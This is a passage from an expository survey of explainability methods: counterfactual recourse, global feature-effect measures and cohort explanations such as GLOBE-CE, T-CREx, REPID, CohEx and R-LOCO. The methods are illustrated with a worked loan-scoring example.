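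The nearest counterfactual may also be one that this particular person can't use. Ana may have no prospect of a raise, while another applicant may need the loan now. DiCE, which Mothilal and colleagues published in 2020, therefore looks for several counterfactuals that differ from one another. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, report that it finds them by gradient descent. *ReasonX* borrows DiCE's measure of diversity in a formula that makes the trade-off easy to see. For a set of *n* counterfactuals *x*₁ to *xₙ*, it minimises

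(*λ*/*n*) Σ *d*(*x*, *xᵢ*) − (1/*n*²) Σ Σ *d*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*).

The first part is the average distance from the original case, and the second rewards distance between the counterfactuals in the set. With the 24-month MAD, Ana's two counterfactuals lie 0.8 and 0.25 from her and 1.05 from each other. At *λ* = 1.5 the pair gets 0.26. Waiting six months and waiting seven months are both closer to her than the raise, but they are almost the same advice, so that pair gets a worse value of 0.39. If *λ* is below 1, pairs far from Ana, such as a large raise and a five-year wait, get better values unless the program limits the candidates.

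*ReasonX* produces varied answers without such a formula by solving the problem separately for each branch of the decision tree that ends in the wanted prediction. The lender's rules form a small tree with two such branches, so Ana would get both answers, each with its distance.

Some counterfactuals describe people who couldn't exist, such as the student with a grade average of −1.6. Restricting each feature to the range seen in the data removes the crudest cases, but it still allows impossible combinations of ordinary values, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of credit history. FACE, a method by Poyiadzi and colleagues, addresses plausibility more thoroughly. As Rawal and Lakkaraju describe it, FACE looks for a counterfactual connected to the original case by a path through densely populated parts of the data, so that each step resembles real people.

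A plausible counterfactual may still be out of reach for the applicant. Suppose a customer has 25 months of history, an income of $60,000 and 2 missed payments. He scores 80 − 30 = 50, and the lender refuses him. With 23 months of history he would have scored 70, so his nearest counterfactual is to have been a customer for two fewer months, a distance of 2/24 = 0.08. This shows that the model penalises him for staying, but it is useless as advice because he cannot shorten his history.

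Recourse methods deal with this by restricting which features may change and in which direction. Ustun and colleagues (2019) did so for linear models with integer programming, which searches a limited set of allowed values for the combination that requires the least change and meets every condition. *ReasonX* lets the user specify the conditions, such as that birthplace must stay the same, age may only increase, and an amount in dollars must change along with the same amount in euros. If the customer's history may only grow, his nearest counterfactual has one fewer missed payment, which gives him 65 points.

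Ustun and colleagues' method needs a linear formula, so Rawal and Lakkaraju tried to extend it to other models by running it on LIME's local formulas. The success of the recommended changes depended heavily on how closely those formulas matched the model. The changes produced the wanted prediction for 99% of people with a neural network trained on criminal-justice records (the COMPAS dataset), but for only 10% with the same kind of network trained on German credit data.

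A possible change may still be hard to make. The MAD measures how much people differ, not how easily one person can change. Rawal and Lakkaraju propose asking experts which of two features is harder to change and turning the answers into costs. In their model, the probability that an expert calls feature *i* harder than feature *j* is *e*^*βᵢ* / (*e*^*βᵢ* + *e*^*βⱼ*), where the *β*s are the costs. If three out of four experts think that raising one's income is harder than waiting, the cost for income is 1.1 higher than the cost for waiting. In their own experiments they generated the comparisons at random, so the low costs they report don't show that real people would find the recommended changes easy.

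### Explaining the model and advising the applicant

All the calculations so far change some features and hold the rest constant. A person who acts on the result can't always hold the rest constant. Ben, like Ana, has 18 months of history and an income of $42,000, but he has missed 2 payments. The lender scores him 52 and correctly explains that he would have been approved with $8,000 more income. Ben finds a job that pays $8,000 more and applies again six months later. He now has two years of history, so his income no longer counts and his score is 80 − 30 = 50, which is 2 points lower than before.

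The explanation still correctly described what the model would have done with a different file on the day of the decision. But Ben needed a forecast of what the model would do with the file he could produce, which depends on how his features influence one another and change over time. Rawal and Lakkaraju note that using counterfactuals as recourse involves causal assumptions, which may not hold in the real world.

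Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera made the distinction central in 2020 by proposing to search for interventions instead of altered cases. An intervention changes one feature, and a causal model predicts its effects on the others. The program then compares the effort the actions require and checks the prediction for the resulting case. For Ben, the causal model would have to account for the months it takes to find a new job, during which his credit history grows.

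This is the right approach for advice, but it requires causal knowledge that few organisations have. Wachter and colleagues anticipated the objection and deliberately kept their features independent. They doubted that a company could build an accurate causal model of, say, age, weight and number of pregnancies, let alone explain it to a customer. They also wanted counterfactuals to help people see when an error in their data mattered, and independence is a reasonable assumption for that use. If a typing error puts Ana's income at $42,000 instead of $52,000, correcting it changes nothing else in her file.

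Changing a model's prediction doesn't necessarily change the outcome it predicts. Wachter and colleagues also generated counterfactuals for a network that estimates the risk of diabetes, such as the insulin level at which a woman's risk score would be 0.51. Reaching that level would change her score, but we can't tell from the model's predictions whether it would change her health.

Advice can also stop working if a lender retrains its model before the person acts on it. To imitate retraining, *ReasonX* trained two small decision trees on separate halves of a census dataset, then looked for the smallest change that would make each tree predict a high income for the same person. The first tree required a capital gain of just over $5,095 and the second just over $5,119, so someone who met only the first tree's minimum would not get a high-income prediction from the second. The program can also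 search for changes that work in both trees, but only if both have already been trained.

### One change for many people

One person's counterfactual can't show an auditor whether a lender demands more of one group than of another. *GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) points out that such a counterfactual may even suggest that a model is unbiased when it is biased overall. A group counterfactual therefore describes one change, or a small set of rules, for many people.

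Suppose the lender has refused three new customers with incomes of $42,000, $45,000 and $48,000. Each needs an income of $50,000 to be approved, so they are short by $8,000, $5,000 and $2,000, an average of $5,000. The simplest group counterfactual is the same increase in income for all three.

| Explanation | Customers it would get approved | Average rise for those customers |
|---|---|---|
| All earn $2,000 more | 1 | $2,000 |
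| All earn $5,000 more | 2 | $5,000 |
| All earn $8,000 more | 3 | $8,000 |
| All earn more, each by the amount needed | 3 | $5,000 |

A fixed change that works for everyone in a group must be as large as the largest change any member needs, which is more than the others need. A smaller change leaves some people out. For example, raising everyone's income by the average amount needed is still not enough for the customer who earns $42,000.

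The earliest method of this kind came from biology. *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations* (Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues, 2020) used measurements of gene activity in single cells, which a model had placed on a map where they formed clusters. To find out what separates one cluster from another, the researchers looked for a single shift in gene activity that would move the cells of the first cluster into the second. Subtracting one cluster's average from the other's gave a shift in many hundreds of genes, and when they kept only the 250 largest changes, the shifted cells mostly missed the second cluster. They therefore searched for a shift that brings the first cluster's average cell close to the second cluster's average on the map, and penalized the total size of the changes so that few genes are involved.

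Aiming for the target group's average suits a biologist who wants to describe how two groups differ. It requires a larger change than necessary for recourse, where people only need to cross the model's decision boundary. If approved new customers earn $70,000 on average and the three refused customers average $45,000, matching the averages would take a rise of $25,000, about three times what the refused customer furthest from approval needs.

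GLOBE-CE, a method by Ley and colleagues, avoids the trade-off in the table by finding one direction of change *δ* for the whole group and a separate multiplier *k* for each person, so that the altered case is *x* + *kδ*. In their experiments, the program first generated many random directions of the same size and kept the one that changed the most predictions. It then scaled that direction for each person to find the smallest multiplier that changed their prediction. For the three customers, the direction is "more income" and the multipliers give the bottom row of the table.

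This makes comparisons between groups more trustworthy. A second group of three refused customers might all earn $45,000. Each would need a rise of $5,000, which is also the first group's average. A fixed rise of $5,000 would be enough for everyone in the second group, but the first group needs a fixed rise of $8,000. An auditor who compared the two fixed rises would conclude that the lender asks $3,000 more of the first group. Ley and colleagues argue that a comparison is reliable only if the explanations cover as many people as possible with the smallest possible changes.

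When a group shares a direction, its explanation is no longer complete in one sentence. It consists of a direction and a range of amounts, and each customer still has to look up his own amount. Sharing a direction also works only if that direction suits the whole group. If the lender adds an established customer with 2 missed payments, no increase in income will help him. GLOBE-CE can return several directions in such cases, but a reader also needs to know which customers each one applies to.

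### Rules for subgroups

Rawal and Lakkaraju propose AReS, a method that produces two-level rules stating both a change and the people it applies to. The outer level describes a subgroup, such as customers with under 2 years of history. The inner level gives a current condition and a new one, such as "if income is between $40,000 and $50,000, change it to between $50,000 and $60,000".

The program first collects conditions that occur frequently in the data. It then chooses a set of rules that should cover many people, fail for few of them, and recommend small changes to features that are easy to change. The user limits the number of rules, their length and the number of subgroups. An auditor interested in foreign workers, for example, can require the outer level to use foreign-worker status. If the user allows only one rule and it describes a single person, the problem reduces to finding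 an ordinary individual counterfactual. In Rawal and Lakkaraju's experiments, accuracy stopped improving at about 10 to 15 rules.

AReS is slow because it has to divide numerical features into ranges and search an enormous number of combinations. Ley and colleagues compared it with GLOBE-CE on neural networks. On the German credit data, AReS took 45 minutes to find changes that worked for 73% of the refused applicants, while GLOBE-CE took about 2 seconds to find them for 85%. On a larger credit dataset with mostly numerical features, AReS found them for only 5% after nearly three hours, while GLOBE-CE found them for 93% in 5 seconds. But when the German credit model was a simple logistic regression, AReS found them for slightly more applicants than GLOBE-CE did.

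T-CREx, which Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse*, introduced, gets its ranges from the model's behaviour. It works as follows:

1. It fits a decision tree to the model's predictions. Each branch of the tree defines a box, i.e. a range for some of the features.
2. It keeps the largest boxes in which at least a chosen share of real cases, such as 90%, get the wanted prediction. Each box must also hold a minimum share of the data, 2% in the main experiments.
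3. For every part of the input space, it picks the box that requires the fewest features to change. If there is a tie, the box with more real cases wins.
4. It fits a second tree to these choices. The result is a set of "metarules", which state who should use which rule.

In the loan model, a tree that first splits customers by history would yield two boxes. One contains new customers who earn at least $50,000, and the other contains established customers with at most 1 missed payment. Most established customers have a good enough record, while fewer than half of the new ones earn enough, so the second box holds more people. The metarules are then:

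- Refused new customers with at most 1 missed payment should wait until they have two years of history.
- Refused new customers with 2 or more missed payments should earn at least $50,000 while their history is under two years.
- Refused established customers should get down to 1 missed payment.

The second line would have helped Ben because it contains the condition that his explanation left out. Bewley and colleagues stress that their rules list both what has to change and what has to stay within a range. A rule that sets a target income also avoids the trade-off between fixed rises. The single rule "Earn at least $50,000" works for all three refused customers, and none of them has to raise his income by more than he needs.

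The first line shows a weakness of T-CREx, which counts how many features change but ignores by how much. A customer with one month of history and an income of $49,500 would therefore be advised to wait 23 months, when a $500 raise would be enough. Bewley and colleagues left distance out deliberately because it varies from person to person, so including it would mean that no sizeable group was sure to share the same best rule. The omission did less harm in their tests than the example suggests, and T-CREx's changes were smaller than those of two of the three rival methods on seven of nine datasets. They also concede that T-CREx cannot rule out impossible changes. On a diabetes dataset, the best rule for 12 of 23 patients was to have a glucose level of at most 139.5 and be no older than 30. Several of the 12 already had a low enough glucose level, so the only change left for them was to become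 younger.

*ReasonX* computes counterfactual explanations for everyone who fits conditions the user sets, with other features left open. For example, the user could specify all customers with under 2 years of history and an income between $42,000 and $48,000, and hold history fixed. The result would be that the lender approves them at an income of $50,000 or more. The program doesn't need a list of actual customers, but if the model isn't a decision tree, it has to use a surrogate tree.

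The smallest change the program returns for a group may not work for every member, because it comes from the closest pair of one member and one approved case. Here that member is the customer at the top of the range, who needs a rise of $2,000. The same rise would leave the other two refused.

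## How global explanations are computed, and how cohorts refine them

A group counterfactual describes a change that would alter many decisions. Most global explanations are broader, describing which features matter across all the model's cases and how they affect its predictions. An analyst can compute them by shuffling a feature, setting it to different values, training a readable model to imitate the original, or collecting explanations of single cases. Each approach reduces many different cases to a few numbers or pictures, which can hide differences between cases, as the loan model shows.

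The calculations below use the earlier assumptions that the lender's three features are independent and that its customers average $50,000 in income and 0.6 missed payments. They also assume standard deviations of $20,000 for income and 0.8 for missed payments.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model's predictions become when an analyst shuffles one feature's values among the cases. Shuffling keeps the same set of values but breaks their connection to everything else in each row. The importance of feature *j* is

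PI*ⱼ* = average of *L*(*y*, *f*(*x*⁽*ʲ*⁾)) − average of *L*(*y*, *f*(*x*)),

where *y* is the known outcome, *L* is a measure of error such as the squared difference, and *x*⁽*ʲ*⁾ is the case *x* with its value of feature *j* taken from another case. The analyst doesn't have to retrain the model.

For the lender, let *y* be the true score, so the error before shuffling is zero. Shuffling incomes changes only the scores of customers with short histories. The squared gap between two randomly chosen incomes averages twice the variance, or 2 × 20² = 800. Established customers' scores don't change, so the average over everyone is 400. The other figures are calculated the same way, except that in the cohort columns the analyst shuffles values only within the cohort.

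| Permutation importance (squared points) | All customers | Under 2 years | 2 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 400 | 800 | 0 |
| Length of history | 333 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payments | 144 | 0 | 288 |

The global ranking puts income first, yet income has no effect on half of the customers. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) attributes such problems to interactions. Two features interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Here, the effect of income depends on credit history. When features interact, a global figure averages effects that differ from case to case.

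Length of history drops to zero in both cohort columns, because no change within a cohort switches a customer to the other formula. Someone who read only the column for short histories would not learn that Ana could get approved by waiting six months. That information is in the boundary between the cohorts, so a cohort explanation has to state the boundary as well as the effects on each side.

### Partial dependence and the averaging problem

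Permutation importance doesn't show whether a higher income raises or lowers the score. A partial dependence plot, which Friedman introduced in 2001, does. The analyst gives every case the same value *v* for one feature, leaves the other features as they are, and averages the predictions:

PD*ⱼ*(*v*) = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*v*, the other features of case *i*).

Repeating this for a range of values gives a curve. If every customer of the lender earned *v* thousand dollars, those with short histories would score *v* + 10 and established ones would still average 71. The curve for income is therefore 0.5(*v* + 10) + 0.5 × 71 = 0.5*v* + 40.5. For *m* missed payments, the curve is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5(80 − 15*m*) = 70 − 7.5*m*.

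| Slope of the partial dependence curve | All customers | Under 2 years | 2 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points per $1,000 of income | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Points per missed payment | −7.5 | 0 | −15 |

The global slopes are the same as those LIME gave for Ana at an unlimited bandwidth, and they are not correct for any customer. Splitting the customers into two cohorts at two years of history recovers both of the lender's formulas exactly.

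Averaging can also hide an effect completely. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, simulated data in which a feature had a slope of +3 if a second feature was positive and −3 otherwise. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases, and it predicted new cases well (R² = 0.94). The partial dependence curve was almost flat, so an analyst who relied on it would have concluded that the feature didn't matter. They also found that, in a model of bike rentals, the effect of the hour of the day differed between working days and other days, which the global curve did not show.

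One remedy is to plot a separate curve for each case, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The partial dependence curve is the average of these. For the lender, half of the income curves would rise and half would be flat, so an analyst would see that the average describes none of the cases. However, ICE curves don't identify the feature responsible for the difference. An analyst can colour them by a suspected feature, but a clear pattern is hard to find when several features interact.

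When features are correlated, partial dependence also relies on predictions for unrealistic cases. Suppose that none of the lender's new customers earns more than $80,000. The calculation still includes a predicted score for each of them at $150,000, although the training data contained no such customer. Accumulated local effects (ALE), a method by Apley and Zhu, avoids this. It divides the feature's range into short intervals and, in each one, uses only the cases that already fall there. It computes how much the prediction for each case changes between the lower and upper ends of the interval, averages these changes, and adds up the averages from left to right. If 80% of the customers who earn around $40,000 have short histories, but only 20% of those who earn around $75,000 do, the ALE curve rises by 0.8 points per $1,000 around $40,000 and by 0.2 around $75,000. These figures describe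 realistic customers, but each still averages an effect of 1 point per $1,000 for customers with short histories and 0 for the others.

### Global surrogates

A global surrogate is a readable model that an analyst trains to imitate the black box on all its cases. The training works as usual, except that the black box's predictions take the place of the known outcomes:

choose *g* to minimise Σ (*f*(*xᵢ*) − *g*(*xᵢ*))².

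If *g* must be a linear formula, the best surrogate for the lender's model gives 0.5 points per $1,000 of income, −7.5 per missed payment and +11 for an established history. It reproduces only 55% of the variation in scores and gets some decisions badly wrong. For example, a new customer with an income of $70,000 and 2 missed payments scores 80 under the lender's model, well above the pass mark, but the surrogate gives him 59.5, low enough for a refusal.

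A small decision tree that imitates the lender's decisions instead of its scores, like the one that produced the recourse rules for T-CREx, matches every decision. An analyst can't know beforehand which kind of surrogate will suit a model, but can find out by comparing each surrogate's predictions with the model's.

A small tree usually won't be enough for a model with thousands of features. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a method that approximates a classifier over all its cases with a smooth function (using "Parzen windows"), then explains a single case using the function's slope there. They applied it to product-review classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review, so they could check whether each explanation listed the right words. It missed many of them, which they thought was probably because a classifier with so many features is hard to approximate. They note that an explanation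 faithful to the whole model would also be faithful locally, but that one people can read is still hard to find for complex models.

### Pooling local explanations with SP-LIME

An analyst who can't find a good simple formula for the whole model can look at explanations of individual cases instead. Reading thousands of them would take too long, so the analyst has to select a few. SP-LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed along with LIME, chooses a set that covers the most important features while avoiding repetition.

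The program first runs LIME on all *n* cases and arranges the results in a matrix *W*, with a row for each case and a column for each feature. The entry *Wᵢⱼ* is the absolute size of feature *j*'s weight in the explanation of case *i*. For texts, the importance of a feature is

*Iⱼ* = √(Σ*ᵢ* *Wᵢⱼ*),

so a word that appears in many explanations gets a high score. The coverage of a set *V* of cases is the total importance of all the features that appear in at least one of its explanations:

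*c*(*V*) = Σ*ⱼ* *Iⱼ* · [1 if *Wᵢⱼ* > 0 for some case *i* in *V*, otherwise 0].

SP-LIME aims to find the set of at most *B* cases with the highest coverage, where *B* is the number of explanations the user is willing to read. This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance quickly. SP-LIME therefore starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the case that raises the coverage most.

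This greedy procedure works reasonably well because the gains diminish. Each feature counts only once, so a case never adds more coverage to a large set than it would have added to a smaller part of that set. Functions with this property are called submodular, and a standard theorem guarantees that the greedy procedure achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

Suppose the lender explains five customers, and that for simplicity every weight is either 1 or 0.

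| | Income | Length of history | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (18 months) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New customer (3 months) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New customer (5 months) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Established customer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Established customer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *Importance I* | *1.73* | *1* | *1.41* |

SP-LIME picks Ana first because her explanation covers features with a total importance of 2.73, more than anyone else's. Either established customer's explanation then adds 1.41, and further explanations add nothing. With a budget of two explanations, the user sees all three features and can tell that the model treats the two customers differently. But the user doesn't learn how many customers resemble each of them or where one kind ends and the other begins.

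The formula also ignores the direction of an effect, since *W* contains absolute values. In the simulation with slopes of +3 and −3, one case with a slope of +3 would cover the feature. A case with a slope of −3 would then count as redundant, although it would show the user that the effect can reverse. Because SP-LIME selects cases to cover features, its selection could leave out some kinds of model behaviour that a user wants to know about.

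The method is also slow, because the program has to explain every case before it can choose. At 2016 speeds, 1,000 cases would take up to 50 minutes for a random forest and about a week for an image classifier. Images also have no obvious matrix, because the third patch of one picture does not correspond to the third patch of another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing patches by something like their colours, but left this to future work.

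### Cohorts chosen in advance

The simplest way to get a cohort explanation is to choose the group first and then explain it. In *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer*, Cavus, Stańdo and Biecek (2023) explained models that estimate the probability that a shot becomes a goal. They averaged the SHAP values of all the shots by a particular player or team, because explaining one shot reveals little about a player and an explanation that covers every player's shots isn't specific to any of them.

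Cavus and colleagues distinguish three ways to make an explanation for a group. An analyst can train a new model on the group's data and explain that, average the existing model's predictions for the group, or average its explanations. They chose to average the explanations. For an audit, training a new model would be a mistake, because the new model might work differently from the one that made the decisions.

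A group chosen in advance has an obvious meaning, and it can be defined by information the model never receives, such as a customer's region or age. But its boundary may not match any change in the model's behaviour. If short and long histories are equally common in every region, the lender's partial dependence slopes will be 0.5 and −7.5 in each region. An auditor who saw no difference between regions could wrongly conclude that the global averages describe everyone. Age bands would help a little. If 90% of customers under 25 have short histories, the slopes for that group are 0.9 and −1.5, close to the formula that applies to most of them.

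### Clustering similar effects

Alternatively, a program can look for groups in which the model behaves uniformly. In *VINE* (2019), Britton groups a feature's ICE curves by similarity and plots one central curve for each group. He compares the curves' slopes because comparing their heights produced groups that a person would recognise as wrong. In the lender's model, for example, an established customer's income curve is flat at 80 if she has a clean record and flat at 50 if she has 2 missed payments. The curves are far apart, but they belong in the same group because income has no effect in either case.

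Britton tried five clustering algorithms and found two acceptable. One was about 2.5 times faster, but he used the slower one for his examples because it separated the groups more cleanly.

After grouping the curves, VINE has to describe who belongs to each group. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio explain that it looks for the single yes-or-no question that best separates each cluster from the rest, then merges clusters with similar questions. With two clusters, this would work perfectly for the lender's income curves, and the question would be whether the customer has two years of history. But the user has to choose the number of clusters, and the descriptions may overlap because VINE finds each cluster's question separately. In one of their simulations, VINE found sensible groups when they asked for two clusters. When they asked for five, it merged them into three, two of which still mixed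 cases with different effects.

### Splitting the cases with a tree

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio's method, REPID, finds the groups and their descriptions at the same time. It works like an ordinary decision tree, except that it splits the data to make the ICE curves within each group as similar as possible.

The program first subtracts each curve's own average, so that only its shape matters. For a group *N*, it then adds up the squared distances between the individual curves and the group's average curve, over all the values on a grid:

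*R*(*N*) = Σ*ₖ* Σ*ᵢ* ( *f*ᶜ(*vₖ*, case *i*) − average of *f*ᶜ(*vₖ*) over *N* )²,

where *f*ᶜ is the centred curve and *vₖ* is a value on the grid. It tries every possible split of the other features and picks the one that gives the lowest total *R* for the two resulting groups. It then repeats the process within each group.

Suppose the grid for income is $30,000, $50,000 and $70,000. A new customer's centred curve is −20, 0, 20, and an established customer's is 0, 0, 0. Their average is −10, 0, 10, so each customer contributes 10² + 0² + 10² = 200 to *R*, and *R* is 20,000 for 100 customers. Splitting by missed payments leaves *R* at 20,000, because both groups still contain equal numbers of new and established customers. Splitting at two years of history reduces *R* to zero, so the program makes that split and stops.

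The reduction in *R* also measures how strongly two features interact. In a simulation with a random forest, the effect of one feature depended strongly on a second and weakly on a third. REPID split first on the second feature, which removed 83.5% of the differences between the curves, and then on the third, which removed another 14%. It didn't split on any of the three irrelevant features.

The paper's real-data example is a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The partial dependence curve for age fell until about 20 and was flat afterwards. REPID split the passengers by sex, class and fare, and produced a regional curve for each group. The predicted chance of survival was high at all ages for women who had paid a high fare or travelled in the upper or middle class, but for men in the middle and lower classes it fell steeply between birth and the age of 20 to 30.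 The split removed 64% of the differences between individual passengers' curves, so a good deal of variation remained within the groups.

REPID explains one feature at a time, and the groups it finds for age may be useless for understanding the effect of fare. GADGET, a later method by Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, looks for one set of groups that suits several features. The analyst lists the features to explain and the features the program may split on. For each possible split, the program adds up *R* across all the features to explain, then chooses the split with the lowest total. In the lender example, a single split at two years suits both income and missed payments.

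GADGET also works with ALE and SHAP values, so an analyst with correlated features can avoid the unrealistic cases that partial dependence requires. Herbinger and colleagues prove that with enough splits the differences caused by interactions disappear, provided the program can split on every feature that interacts with those being explained. If the analyst left out length of history, no number of splits on the lender's other features would separate the two formulas. Herbinger and colleagues add that one would rarely want to run the method to the end, because it could produce many tiny groups.

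### CohEx

Even when a cohort is well chosen, its pooled local explanations can reflect cases outside it. Meng and colleagues designed CohEx, published in the AAAI conference proceedings in April 2025, to prevent this.

The same problem occurs in the loan model. An established customer with an income of $70,000 gets the same score as one with $50,000, yet SHAP credits her income with 5 points. That is half of the 10 points by which the extra $20,000 would raise her expected score if her length of history were unknown. If the lender doubled the weight of income for new customers, SHAP would credit her income with 10 points, even though the scoring of established customers had not changed. If SHAP compares her only with established customers, it correctly credits her income with zero points.

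Meng and colleagues list five properties that a cohort explanation should have, and give a measure for most of them:

- *Generalizability*: the cohort's explanation should be close to the explanations of its members. The measure is the average squared distance between them.
- *Conciseness*: there should be few cohorts.
- *Disjoint cohorts*: the cohorts should occupy separate regions of the input space, since it is otherwise hard to say what a cohort represents.
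- *Locality*: behaviour outside the cohort should not affect its explanation. To test this, they replace some of the model's predictions outside the cohort with random ones and measure how much the explanation changes.
- *Stability*: repeated runs should find the same cohorts, and adding one random case to a cohort should barely change its explanation.

CohEx turns a local method such as LIME or SHAP into a cohort method as follows:

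1. It picks *k* cases at random as centres and assigns every case to the nearest one.
2. It recomputes the local explanation of every case, using only the data in that case's cohort, and averages the results for each cohort.
3. It moves to a better set of centres by randomly adding and removing some, and keeps changes that make the explanations within the cohorts more alike. Cases still belong to the nearest centre, so the cohorts can't overlap.
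4. It returns to step 2, because the new membership changes the explanations, and stops when several rounds have brought no improvement.
5. It repeats the whole process from other random centres and keeps the best result.

The loop has no guarantee of settling on a final answer, which is why the program needs a rule for stopping.

Meng and colleagues tested CohEx on the synthetic diagnosis model from their introductory example, a model of hourly bike rentals, and a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. They compared it with VINE, REPID and a version of CohEx that computes the explanations only once. They also compared it with GALE, which reweights pooled explanations, in the tests where GALE applied. A lower locality loss is better, and its scale differs between the tests. A cohort stability of 100% means that every run found the same cohorts, and 0% means that the runs agreed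 no more than expected by chance.

| Test (local method) | Locality loss, CohEx | Locality loss, rivals | Cohort stability, CohEx | Cohort stability, REPID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic patients (LIME) | 0.0052 | 0.0157 to 0.1011 | 41% | 47% |
| Bike rentals (SHAP) | 0.50 | 2.53 to 3.60 | 44% | 100% |
| Digits (DeepLIFT) | 0.0010 | 0.0127 to 0.1417 | 33% | 100% |

CohEx had by far the lowest locality loss in all three tests. Recomputing the explanations is responsible, since the version that computes them only once had a loss of 0.0157 for the patients and 3.19 for the bikes. Recomputing also let CohEx find a group of patients for whom family history mattered more than age. No other method found such a group, because the original LIME explanations ranked age higher for nearly everyone.

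CohEx's weakness is that it finds different cohorts when rerun on the same data. REPID's 100% stability doesn't show whether it would find the same groups in a new sample of customers, because a tree given the same inputs always makes the same splits. Its developers acknowledge that such trees have a reputation for instability. Meng and colleagues also replaced REPID's partial dependence curves with the local method used in each test. With LIME, whose results vary from run to run, REPID's stability was only 47% for the patients and below 2% for the bikes, while CohEx's was 0% for the bikes.

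The choice of local method affected the other results too. With SHAP instead of LIME on the patient data, VINE and REPID found cohorts whose members had almost identical explanations, and found the same cohorts every time. CohEx's stability was 39%, and its members' explanations were less alike. Meng and colleagues argue that several of the rival methods' cohorts had the same explanation and so gave the user little information.

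An auditor needs cohorts that she can name in a report and find again a year later, so a tree seems the better way to define them. Recomputing the explanations from a cohort's own data is valuable however the cohorts are defined, and an analyst can do it without the rest of CohEx once the membership is fixed.

### R-LOCO

A cohort explanation can also explain an individual applicant's case, such as Ana's, if the cohort is uniform. R-LOCO, Amoukou and Brunel's regional method, uses cohorts this way and is meant to avoid the kind of error found in the LIME and SHAP explanations, where Ana's missed payment counted against her.

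R-LOCO builds on a global method called LOCO ("leave out covariates"). LOCO compares a predictor *f*₀ that uses all the features with another, *f*₋*ⱼ*, that an analyst trains without feature *j*. The importance of *j* is the average loss of accuracy:

*Ψⱼ* = average of *Δⱼ*, with *Δⱼ* = *V*(*f*₀(*x*), *y*) − *V*(*f*₋*ⱼ*(*x*), *y*),

where *V* measures how good a prediction is. R-LOCO calculates *Δⱼ* for every case and every feature, so that each case has a list of importance scores. It clusters the cases by these lists and averages the scores within each cluster. A new case joins the cluster whose members are closest to it in the original features. The program needs only a table of inputs and predictions, so an auditor could use it without being able to query the model.

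With the squared error, Ana's scores are 64 for income, 42 for length of history and 0 for missed payments. If her cluster consists of all customers with short histories, R-LOCO gives her the cluster's average scores, which are 400, 166 and 0. The 0 for missed payments is correct. But a new customer with an income of $120,000 gets the same explanation, which doesn't show that income helped him and hurt her.

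Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on artificial models in which one or two features decide which formula applies. The simplest model adds features 1 and 2 if feature 6 is negative or zero, and features 3 and 4 if it is positive. For each method, they counted how many of the features in the relevant formula it ranked at the top, leaving out the features that choose the formula.

| Share of the relevant features found | Two linear formulas | Two curved formulas | Formulas with interactions |
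|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| LOCO (global) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |

These results probably exaggerate R-LOCO's advantage. SHAP's score of 41% is hard to reconcile with the model it explains. As in the loan model, a feature's exact SHAP value is 0.75 times the feature's value if the relevant formula uses it, and 0.25 times if only the other formula does. Ranking features by these values should find about 80% of the relevant ones. The test also favours averages. If a relevant feature is close to zero in a particular case, it contributes almost nothing to that prediction, so SHAP correctly gives it a small value, but the test counts this as a miss.

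Amoukou and Brunel ran two tests on real data, using models of diabetes and California house prices. They set the features that each method ranked highest to zero and measured how much worse the predictions became. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On the housing data, it was best at finding the three most important features, while FDT, another regional method, was slightly better at finding the rest. R-LOCO took 34 seconds to prepare for the housing data and then explained the cases in 0.03 seconds. LIME needed almost no preparation but took 35 seconds to explain them, so R-LOCO saves time only when there are many cases to explain.

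The method depends on accurate clusters. If a cluster contains cases from another region, the error in the explanation grows in proportion to their share. Two regions may also have importance scores that are too similar to separate. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a model that returns feature 2 if feature 1 is positive or zero, and minus feature 2 otherwise. The squared scores are the same in both regions, so the program can't separate them unless it also records the direction of each change. The loan model has a milder version of the problem. A new customer with an income of exactly $50,000 gets an income score of zero, because leaving out his income would not change his predicted score, so the program might put him in a cluster of established customers.

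### How many cohorts, and who is in them

In all of these methods, the user controls the number of cohorts directly or indirectly. Users of VINE and CohEx specify the number itself. Users of REPID and GADGET set limits on the depth of the tree or the size of the groups, and REPID can also stop when a split achieves too little compared with the one before it.

More cohorts always allow a closer fit, so fit alone can't determine how many to use. CohEx penalizes only the cohorts beyond the number the user expected. In the patient example, Meng and colleagues thought that three groups gave the ideal explanation, but they asked for four, and every method returned four. If the lender asked for four, at least two cohorts would have to share a formula. A tree has an advantage because it can stop when further splits bring no improvement.

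Too few cohorts seem to do more harm than too many, as long as each remains large. In the test with interactions, which had four true regions, R-LOCO found 57% of the relevant features with two clusters and 64% with twenty. In the other two tests, the results changed little or irregularly with the number of clusters. But small cohorts make explanations unreliable, especially if the program recomputes them from the cohort's own data. The average income in the comparison group has a standard error of about $900 with 500 new customers and about $4,500 with 20. In the smaller cohort, the SHAP value of a new customer's income could easily shift by 4 or 5 points depending on who else is included. Images are particularly difficult. On a set of 200 handwritten sevens and nines, all the methods that Meng and colleagues tested produced cohorts of very unequal size, and three of VINE's four cohorts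 contained hardly any images.

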